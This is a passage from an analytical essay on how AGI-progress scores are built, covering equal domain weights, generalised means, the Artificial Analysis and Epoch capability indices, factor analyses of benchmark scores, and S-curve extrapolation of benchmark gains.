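Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally, which they describe as "agnosticism" about which abilities matter most. They decided against giving reasoning a larger share of the total because, although reasoning tests predict people's results on other cognitive tests well, the correlation may not hold for AI.

Equal weights still make a claim, namely that a point for speed is worth as much as a point for reasoning. With weight $w_i$ for domain *i* and a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the total is

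$$T = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

GPT-5's total changes with the weights as follows:

| Change | GPT-5's total |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 57% |
| Mathematics removed | 52% |
| Long-term memory storage removed | 63% |
| Weight of mathematics doubled | 61% |
| Weight of long-term memory storage doubled | 52% |
| The three memory domains merged into one | 65% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged into one | 47% |

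Removing any single domain leaves GPT-5's total between 52% and 63%, so no one domain is responsible for the result. Three of the ten domains cover memory, so it makes up 30% of the total, while reasoning makes up only 10%. Merging the three memory domains into one would have a larger effect than removing any domain, raising GPT-5's score to 65% with the same answers.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a quite different list of ten faculties. According to @IT's *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026), they are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Memory takes up only one of the ten places, and mathematics and speed are not listed separately. Weighting these ten faculties equally would produce a different percentage for the same model. Google also ran a public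 competition to design tests for five of the faculties, including learning and attention, because good tests were lacking.

The weights inside a domain are unequal and get less attention. For example, transcribing speech is worth 4 points and planning only 1. Many people would give planning more weight than transcription when judging how close a system is to human intelligence.

Choosing better weights would require deciding what the score is for. If it were meant to predict how well a system does office work, for example, researchers could measure many systems on the ten domains and on office work, then estimate how much each domain contributes. Two scored models are far too few to estimate ten weights. Experts could also vote on the weights, but they would first have to agree on the score's purpose, and people who disagree about the definition of AGI probably wouldn't agree on that either.

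GPT-5's total depends on how the ten domains are weighted. If each domain may have any weight between 5% and 15%, the total can be anything from about 44% to 71%. But GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so its total is at least as high with any set of weights. The framework therefore supports the claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 much better than it supports the claim that GPT-5 is 43 points from AGI.

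### How a strength can hide a zero

An arithmetic mean lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. GPT-5's 10 points for mathematics and 0 for memory storage add as much to its total as 5 points for each would. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

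Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants the total itself to punish such gaps. He uses the generalised mean, in which an exponent *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. With *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As *p* falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

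Suppose a system scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another. The arithmetic mean of its scores is 50%, the geometric mean is 30% and the harmonic mean is 18%. For a system that scores 50% in both domains, all three means are 50%.

Fourati considers the lowest score too strict for tracking progress, because it wouldn't change if every other domain improved. He therefore averages the generalised mean over all values of *p* from −1 to 1:

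$$C = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

GPT-5 scores 24% on this coherence measure, and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati based the GPT-5 figure on its earlier total of 58%, and the corrected scores lower it to about 23%.

The zero for memory storage has a large influence on these results. A geometric mean with a zero in it is always zero, and the harmonic mean involves dividing by the score, which doesn't work with zero at all. Fourati solves this by replacing each zero with one millionth. The table shows what other values would do to GPT-5's result if its nine other scores stayed the same:

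| Score for memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict means taken as 0) | 57% | 0% | 22% |
| One millionth | 57% | 15% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 57% | 31% | 28% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 36% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 54% |

The first three rows differ too little for an ordinary memory test to distinguish them, yet their geometric means range from 0% to 31%. The coherence measure is steadier, but it jumps when a model gets its first point. A score of 10% for memory storage is one point out of ten, which a model could earn by reproducing short texts after two days. That point would raise GPT-5's coherence from 23% to 48%, a 25-point increase that greatly overstates how much closer to AGI the model would be.

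In a similar example, Fourati raises the memory storage score to 30%. He sees the large gain as a strength of the measure, since fixing the worst weakness should count most. That is reasonable as a guide to what developers should work on, but less convincing as a measure of distance from AGI, because most of the gain comes from raising the score above zero, and a model can score zero just by missing a pass mark.

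The range of *p* is also a choice. For GPT-5, nearly all values of *p* below zero give a result close to 0%, so half of the range contributes almost nothing. If Fourati had averaged only from 0 to 1, GPT-5 would score about 45%.

He offers two benchmark results as evidence that the lower figure is better. Versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Both are closer to the coherence measure than to the arithmetic mean. But the percentages are on different scales, and an easier set of puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

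Fourati argues mainly that abilities depend on each other. People need working memory to reason and long-term memory to learn, and a complex machine is often only as good as its worst part. He's right that a zero for memory is a serious problem that an average conceals. But he doesn't show how serious each gap is, and the formula treats all ten domains as equally indispensable. He also points out that a geometric mean inside each domain would reduce GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19% and its auditory score from 60% to almost zero, and concludes that 24% is still optimistic. GPT-5 transcribes speech at a human level but got no points for rhythm, musical judgment or recognising the sounds in words. The same rule would give an auditory score of almost zero to a person who understands every word but has no sense of rhythm.

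The choice of mean doesn't affect whether a system is AGI under this definition, because each of these means is 100% when all ten scores are 100% and lower otherwise. The means differ only for systems that fall short of AGI, and those are the systems for which people use the percentage to measure the remaining distance.

### Long contexts and search as substitutes

Hendrycks and colleagues believe current systems look more general than they are because they use their strengths to cover for missing abilities. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and give two examples.

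The first is to put everything the model should remember into a very long context window. A programmer can give a model an entire codebase this way, and it will seem to know the project. But processing so much text is slow and expensive, the model may miss details, and the method fails for tasks that build up over days or weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a dedicated memory module instead, such as a small set of extra weights that the system keeps adjusting as it gains experience.

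The other is to let a model search for facts it can't reliably recall. This reduces false statements, but in their view it hides two weaknesses. The model can't dependably access what it learned in training, and it has no memory of its own that it can update with private conversations and changing circumstances.

One can reply, as in the dispute over whether notes count as learning, that an AI doesn't need to reach a result the way people do. Accepting this reply could raise a model's score. Avoiding hallucinations is worth 4 points, which a model gets if it answers less than 5% of a set of factual questions wrongly without tools, and memory storage is worth 10. If search and saved notes were allowed and solved both problems completely, GPT-5 would score 71%.

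Hendrycks and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about this. They allow search for questions about current affairs, presumably because no model could know yesterday's news from its training. They also give points for generating images, although they say an AI computes an image directly, while a person has to imagine it and usually needs tools to show it to anyone. In both cases, they judge the result, not how the system produced it.

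Experiments could partly settle this too. A system with a full substitute for memory should do as well in the tenth week of a project as in the first, and it should answer questions about things mentioned only in earlier conversations. The low score is fair where substitutes fail such tests, but I think they should count where they pass, because the definition requires an AI to match what an educated adult can do.

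### From differences between people to machines

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another. That doesn't make its abilities the components of every intelligent system.

Factor analysis can only find abilities that vary between people. If every adult passed a test, the method could not detect the ability being tested, however important it was. The framework could therefore miss abilities that people take for granted but machines lack. Initiative may be an example. None of the ten domains covers it directly, and Cai and colleagues attributed GPT-5's poor result on StuLife partly to a lack of it.

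The correlations between human abilities may not carry over to language models either. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others, possibly because good health, schooling and a well-functioning brain help with all of them. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that in a person would probably be the result of a brain injury.

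Someone who is good at completing patterns on an intelligence test will usually also cope well with unfamiliar problems at work, which is why the test is useful. For a model that has trained on similar patterns, a good result is much weaker evidence of this ability. Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent this problem by using two private sets of patterns and advising graders to rephrase questions. They also say they don't treat the result as a sign of a system's overall intelligence.

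To find out whether the human structure applies to AI, researchers would have to give many systems many narrow tests and check whether the scores form the same ten groups. The systems would also need to be reasonably independent, which is difficult when a few companies build most of them with similar methods and data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), whose title refers to the general factor in human intelligence, uses published results for models from GPT-2 to Gemini 3 Pro. Such data can show whether benchmark scores move together across models, but most benchmarks mix several abilities, so they aren't a good test of whether the ten domains are separate in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite studies in which many capabilities rise with the computing power used in training, which could make scores move together for reasons unrelated to how human abilities are organised.

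One can also read the framework as a checklist of things that educated people can do, based on the best available catalogue of mental tests. By that standard, a system that can't remember yesterday's conversation isn't at human level, whether or not memory is a separate component in machines. The checklist supports "not yet AGI" fairly well. It doesn't justify using ten domains rather than eight or fifteen, or adding up the points, so the percentage has weaker support than the individual scores.

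### Why 57% does not mean that 57% of the work is done

A points total counts the tests a system has passed, but the tests weren't designed to take equal amounts of work to pass. The seven missing points for speed depend mostly on how fast a model handles images, sound and a mouse pointer, so models might gain many of them through faster computers and ordinary engineering. The four points for avoiding hallucinations may be harder to gain, since neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any.

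Pass marks also hide progress. If the share of wrong answers on the factual questions fell from 40% to 6% over several years of research, the model's score wouldn't change. A further drop to 4.9% would add all four points at once, although most of the improvement came earlier.

The missing points may not be independent, either. The memory tasks are worth ten points in total, and most of them require a model to keep information from one session to the next. A single good method of storing experience could earn most of the ten points and might also help a model adapt to changing rules. But if each type of memory needs its own solution, the same points could take much longer to earn, even though the current score is zero in either case.

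In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% within the next year was unlikely. They based this on specific unsolved problems, such as hallucinations, continual learning and intuitive physics, rather than on the size of the 43-point gap.

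## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities and then looked for tests of them. Two widely quoted indices start with existing benchmarks instead. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, uses a statistical method from educational testing to estimate a single ability for each model.

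### A weighted average of nine benchmarks

Artificial Analysis runs every test itself and applies the same settings to all models. Version 5.0.1 of its index, the current one in late November 2026, has these components:

| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces documents for simulated business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Completes workflows across office applications | 5% |
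| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes real software well enough for its maintainers to accept | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Solves technical tasks by typing commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research workflows by typing commands | 15% |
| Science | CritPt, hard subset | Solves research problems in physics | 10% |
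| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Answers factual questions | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Admits ignorance instead of guessing wrongly | 5% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard exam questions | 10% |

With weight $w_k$ and a score $s_k$ from 0 to 100 for component *k*, the index is

$$I = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Each category has a total weight of 25%, so the index is the plain average of the four category scores. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) lists the category scores of Mistral Large 4 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Their average is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0. The match isn't always this close, because Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating in the total while the separately published rating can still change.

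Some component scores depend on conventions unrelated to the model. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which comes from comparisons between competitors, as in chess. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000 and converts ratings to component scores with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000. GPT-5.5 therefore gets 25 out of 100. If the formula divided by 1000 instead, it would get 50, and its index total would rise by 3.75 points.

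The choice of questions affects an index in the same way. The hard subset of CritPt leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models solved them in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 scores 71% on the full set but 50% on the subset, so using the subset lowers its index score by about two points.

AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit unless the agent does something the task forbids. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under this rule but fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows. Counting only completed workflows would lower the model's overall index score by about 1.3 points.

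Each of these choices is reasonable for comparing models, but together they can change a model's total score by several points. The gap between that score and 100 therefore partly reflects how Artificial Analysis set up the scale.

### How revisions changed the scores

Artificial Analysis revises the index as models improve. In January 2026, version 4.0 replaced three older tests with harder ones, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports. The drop came from the change in tests, so it is not evidence that AI moved further from AGI.

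The changes in September were smaller but also affected the ranking. Astra had 61 points on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3 a few days later. Artificial Analysis (2026) had put Claude Opus 5 first on version 4.1.1, with 63 points. For the other two models in this table, the earlier scores are from version 4.1, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*:

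| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |

Astra and Opus 5 changed places, partly because of the new tests. Opus 5 had scored 89% on the old version of Terminal-Bench, so Astra could score at most 11 points higher. On the new version, Astra scored 59.1% and Opus 5 scored 49.0%, and that gap is worth one index point. Astra also leads on GDP.pdf, which adds at least another half point, but Opus 5 does better on AA-Briefcase. The published component scores don't account for the rest of the four-point swing.

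Revisions can also change how much progress a new model seems to make. On version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 4 September, Astra was four points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Five days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the lead at six points, using version 4.3. The component results show where most of those six points come from:

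| Component | Weight in version 4.3 | Astra's lead over Sol, in points | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 41 | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 | +1.9 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 4 | +0.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 9 | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 | +0.4 |

About a third of Astra's gain comes from the non-hallucination component. Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. A model can earn these points by admitting more often that it doesn't know something. This helps users, but it is probably not what readers imagine when they see "six points more intelligent."

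In October, version 5 changed the index again, raising the share of private questions or answers to 60%. The best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, was then Kimi K3.1 Pro, although its developer had not yet released the full weights. The gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). The site attributes this to developers tuning open models to public questions. That may be right, but version 5 also gave more weight to agentic work and made several tests harder, which could have widened the gap too.

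The overall score also doesn't show what each model is good at. No model led on every component. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, but was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 overall.

Artificial Analysis uses different weights for different purposes. Its indices for individual professions weight capabilities by how often they appear in real tasks in that field. In the finance and accounting index, for example, agentic knowledge work counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%.

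### Estimating an ability with item response theory

Suppose one student scores 80% on an easy exam and another scores 60% on a hard one. Unlike an average, item response theory can compare them fairly if enough other students took both exams, because their results show how much harder the second exam was.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Models are the students and benchmarks are the exam questions. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*, as a share between 0 and 1, is

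$$P_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fitting procedure adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones.

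Here are the expected scores on four invented benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Model at 150 | Model at 160 | Model at 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 140 | 0.1 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Medium | 160 | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Medium, steep | 160 | 0.3 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Hard | 180 | 0.1 | 5% | 12% | 27% |

Nobody chooses weights here, but they arise from the fit. The estimate of a model's ability responds most to benchmarks where a small difference in ability changes the score a lot. This sensitivity is the slope of the curve at the model's position:

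$$g_{m,b} = a_b\, P_{m,b}\,(1 - P_{m,b})$$

If the fit minimises squared errors and the difficulties and slopes stay the same, scoring five percentage points higher on the steep benchmark would raise the estimated ability of a model at 160 by about 0.6 points. The same improvement on the medium benchmark would add 0.2 points, and on the easy or hard one less than 0.1. The steep benchmark therefore has about 62% of the total weight for this model. For a model at 140 it has about 2%, because such a model scores close to zero on it.

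The method can put old and new models on the same scale even when they took different tests. If scores on one test, such as a memory test, don't rise with scores on the others, the method fits a shallow slope to that test and gives it little weight. If every model scores close to zero on a test, that test has almost no influence on any model's estimated ability. A serious gap that all models share, such as GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage, could therefore be nearly invisible in the index.

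### Recent values and growth of the Epoch index

The Decoder reports that in July 2026 Epoch gave Fable 5 an index value of 161 and Opus 5 a value of 159, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. On the Artificial Analysis index at the time, Opus 5 scored 61, Fable 5 scored 60 and Sol scored 59. The two indices rank the three models in opposite orders, so a lead of one or two points on either index doesn't show which model is more capable.

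Over a longer period, scores on the index have risen steadily. GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150 points, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. In an analysis from the same month, Epoch AI estimated that the leading models' scores had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier article *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024, around 90% faster than before that date.

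In the invented example, 14 points on the index would raise a score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 from 50% to about 80%, from 5% to about 18%, or from 90% to 97%. A year of steady progress on the index can therefore appear as a large gain on one benchmark and little change on another.

Artificial Analysis introduced the Progress Index alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The new index follows Epoch's approach and covers major models since November 2022, according to IT之家. The Intelligence Index remains the company's measure for comparing current models.

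### Why neither scale has a mark for AGI

The Epoch index has no natural zero or unit. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores the same, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. The zero and unit are therefore conventions, and a value of 167 is not a count of anything. The index also has no maximum, since a model's ability can always be further above the difficulty of the hardest benchmark.

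The maximum score on the Artificial Analysis index, 100, doesn't represent AGI. Reaching it would require perfect results on all the tests and an AA-Briefcase rating of at least 2500. That rating depends on how the model compares with other models, and the index calculation doesn't use human scores.

The index also leaves out much of what most definitions of AGI require. Artificial Analysis describes it as mainly text-based and in English, and tests speech and other languages separately. AA-Briefcase simulates projects that last several weeks, but the model starts each task in a fresh run, without its own earlier work. A model could therefore score very well without being able to remember what it did the previous week.

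A model could gain ten points on the Artificial Analysis index by improving by ten points on every benchmark, by 40 points on each of the two coding benchmarks, or by 67 points on FrontierCode alone. A ten-point difference on the Epoch index has a more precise meaning, because on any one benchmark it always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. That factor depends on the benchmark's slope, and is about 2.7 for a slope of 0.1 and 20 for a slope of 0.3. Readers still can't tell from the difference which abilities improved.

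Placing people on the Epoch scale would require giving them the same benchmarks under the same conditions and estimating their ability from the results. This works only if the benchmarks that are hard for models are also hard for people, and often they aren't. Suppose a person scores 50% on an abstract puzzle benchmark with difficulty 180 and 12% on a broad factual test with difficulty 140, both with a slope of 0.1. Their estimated ability would be 180 based on the puzzles and 120 based on the factual test. The average of 150 would match neither estimate, and it would change with the number of puzzle and factual tests in the index.

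Anyone setting an AGI threshold would also have to choose a definition of AGI, add tests for the abilities the indices leave out, and decide what score each ability requires. Because a system can have a high total despite scoring zero on one ability, they would probably set a minimum score for each, and then the total would no longer determine whether a system is AGI.

### Whether one number is justified

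The Epoch index assumes that a single ability explains most of the differences between models. Researchers can test this by checking how strongly benchmark scores correlate across models.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, collects published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores are missing, so the main analysis uses the 19 models that have scores on all five of a smaller set of benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, writing short programs and graduate-level science. Krakauer uses principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. This component would capture 100% of the variation if the five scores were perfectly correlated and about 20% if they were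 unrelated.

It captured 90%. In tests of people, the usual figure is 40–60%.

But benchmark scores rise together partly because developers work on almost everything, so newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age, though no single ability causes both. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell to 77%, but all the correlations stayed positive.

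Correlations between benchmark scores don't prove that a single ability lies behind them, since similar training data and more computing power can improve many separate skills at once. The tests may also require some of the same skills, as nearly all of them involve understanding written instructions. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that summarizes scores statistically from one that causes them, and correlations establish only the first.

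The "fall" in the title is less certain. The first component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers specialising. But each group has only seven models, and scores on the older benchmarks were nearing the maximum. When the best models all score around 90% on a test, the remaining differences are partly noise, which weakens correlations even if the underlying abilities haven't changed. A later group, with models that reason at length before answering, has an even lower share of 64% on four benchmarks, but it contains only four models.

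Krakauer also subtracts the first component and correlates what is left of the benchmark scores. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, and he concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. All five benchmarks have almost the same weight in the first component, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five equally variable tests, the correlations would average exactly −0.25 whether or not there were any trade-offs, which is close to the −0.24 that Krakauer reports.

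*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses newer and more consistent data, taken from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks Zhu selected. Four of these, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, represent paid work or multi-step tasks. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis.

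In Zhu's three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half of the differences on this factor. After he adjusted for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 percentage points narrowly missed the 15 he had set in advance, so he reports that test as failed. The margin of error runs from −5 to +33 points, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own under his rule.

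As a more practical test of whether one number is enough, he then tried to predict each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between models, and three factors explained 81%. If a benchmark's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would fall from about 7.1 points to 6.5. The improvement held for linear prediction methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

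So one number summarizes these scores well, but with errors of several points, which are often larger than the difference between two leading models. It is most useful for comparing models from different years and least useful for choosing between current ones. Studies also disagree on the number of factors. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60, and explains that the answer depends partly on the rule for counting them.

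Neither study can show how close models are to AGI. Factor analysis does not detect abilities that all the models lack, so it can find a single strong factor however many abilities they lack.

### How the choice of benchmarks enters the result

In *Benchmark Health Index*, a separate project from the factor analysis, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a score to guide the choice of benchmarks for an index. They collected 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models and rated each from 0 to 1 on three properties. Discrimination is how well a benchmark separates models. Anti-saturation is roughly how much room it leaves above current scores. Impact is how widely developers of capable models report it.

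| Benchmark | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Impact | Health index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 5 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 57 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 140 |

A formula weights the three properties, favoring those that vary a lot between benchmarks and aren't closely related to the other two. The weights are nearly equal, at 32.63% for discrimination, 35.74% for anti-saturation and 31.63% for impact. The health index of Humanity's Last Exam is therefore 0.3263 × 0.6608 + 0.3574 × 0.6299 + 0.3163 × 0.7710, or 0.6846.

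The ranking depends more on the choice of these three properties than on their precise weights. Removing anti-saturation moves benchmarks by an average of 16 places, and one benchmark by 82.

The ratings help explain why the Artificial Analysis score fell so much in January. Version 4.0 removed MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, among other tests. In the health index data, the average score, weighted toward stronger models, is about 83% on MMLU-Pro, 89% on AIME 2025 and 38% on Humanity's Last Exam. An index made up of the first two tests would therefore be nearly 50 points higher than one made up of the third, although different sets of models reported each test.

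Replacing tests that models pass with tests they fail is a sensible way to tell leading models apart, but it means that a low total is partly due to the choice of tests. A model with 53 points isn't 47 points short of a fixed goal, because the publisher will probably replace the tests before any model gets close to 100.

The impact rating is also a problem because it depends on which results developers choose to publish, and they have a reason to prefer tests on which their models do well. A test on which every model does badly may stay out of most technical reports and get a low rating for that reason.

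The three properties in Zhu and colleagues' index concern whether a benchmark is still useful for comparing models. None of them concerns what the benchmark measures, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A test could separate models well, leave plenty of room for improvement and appear in every technical report while measuring something that has little to do with AGI. A test of memory over several weeks on which every model scored zero would get the lowest possible rating for discrimination, even though it might be the best available evidence that none of them is AGI.

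## What a gap in points says about time

A test on which every model scores zero may be strong evidence that none of them is AGI, but it doesn't show how long models will keep scoring zero. GPT-5 was 82.1 points short of a perfect score on StuLife. To convert that gap into years, one needs an estimate of how fast scores on such tests rise and a reason to think that AGI arrives when scores reach the maximum.

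### How quickly low scores have risen

These four benchmarks all started with very low scores:

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later score | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Under 5%, March 2025 | 77%, February 2026 | Same version of the test |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | New scoring rules and new versions of 15 games; 99.9% with another scaffold |
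| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 50 problems at launch, 43 after corrections |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert exam questions) | Under 10%, January 2025 | 44%, February 2026 | 3,000 questions at launch, 2,500 later |

Scores on the first three benchmarks rose from about 5% or less to over 60% within 6 to 14 months. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose more slowly. The February 2026 figures are for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models have probably scored higher.

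Changes to the tests explain little of the rise in scores. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems, but dropping seven unsolved problems from a list of 50 would raise a score of 5% only to about 6%. ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and even the lower one is more than 100 times the best score at launch.

Older benchmarks were able to distinguish between models for longer. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that GLUE, a set of language tests from the late 2010s, did so for about two years, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, for about four. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8% in December 2024, above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49% to 97% in less than two years, though some of its tasks were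 in the models' training data.

### Why new benchmarks start low

A benchmark that current models already pass can't show which is better, so designers aim for low scores from the start. One way is to keep only questions that existing models get wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, experts from many fields submitted questions, and the organisers ran them through several leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly.

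Suppose designers collect 1,000 questions and the best model answers 400 correctly. They drop those 400, so the model scores 0% on the 600 they publish. A year later, a new model answers 600 of the original 1,000 correctly, including the 400 that the old model could answer. The other 200 are in the published benchmark, so the best score there rose from 0% to 33%, while on the full collection it rose from 40% to 60%.

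Luck adds to the effect. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, it will sometimes fail during the filtering, and the designers will keep the question. On a second run, the same model gets about half of these questions right, so its score rises even though the model hasn't changed.

Low scores at a benchmark's launch partly reflect how hard its designers decided to make it. Such scores are still informative if people do well on the same questions, but few people could answer many of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

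### Why early scores are a poor guide to speed

Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A common way to model this is to assume that the odds of solving a task grow by the same factor *g* every year. If *P* is the share of tasks solved and *t* is the time in years, then

$$\frac{P_t}{1-P_t} = \frac{P_0}{1-P_0}\; g^{\,t}$$

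Kaliaperumal fitted this kind of curve to 14 scores on SWE-bench Verified and estimated that the odds grew by a factor of about 5.8 a year. An invented benchmark that starts at 1% and grows at this rate would develop as follows:

| Years after launch | Score | Gain over the year, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 6% | 5 |
| 2 | 25% | 20 |
| 3 | 66% | 41 |
| 4 | 92% | 26 |

A straight line through the first two scores would put the model at 50% in about ten more years, but on the curve it takes about 19 months. Equal gaps in points also take different amounts of time, depending on where they fall on the curve. At this rate, the 45 points from 5% to 50% take 20 months, while the 4.5 points from 95% to 99.5% take 16.

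The formula helps only if one knows *g*, and low scores give poor estimates of it because a single problem can change the estimate substantially. On a test with 50 problems, a model that solves one problem scores 2%. If a model released six months later solves three, the odds have grown at a rate of about 10 times a year. If it solves two, the rate is about 4 times a year.

The growth factor also changes over time. In Kaliaperumal's data, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72.5% in May 2025 to 76.8% in November, a factor of only 1.6 a year. It then rose to 97% by July 2026, a factor of about 30 a year. Some of this jump may come from combining developers' own results with independent ones. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. At 5.8 times a year, going from 0.5% to 62.7% would have taken over three years, but it took less than six months. The comparison is rough because ARC-AGI-3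 scores depend on efficiency as well as the share of levels solved.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no interval scale. On an interval scale, each extra unit is the same size increase, as each degree is for temperature. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Using odds instead of percentages straightens the S-curve but doesn't solve this problem, because equal steps in the odds needn't be equal steps in ability. The formula also doesn't guarantee that progress will continue, since a score can stay at 10% for years if models stop improving at what the test requires.

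### What happened when tests saturated

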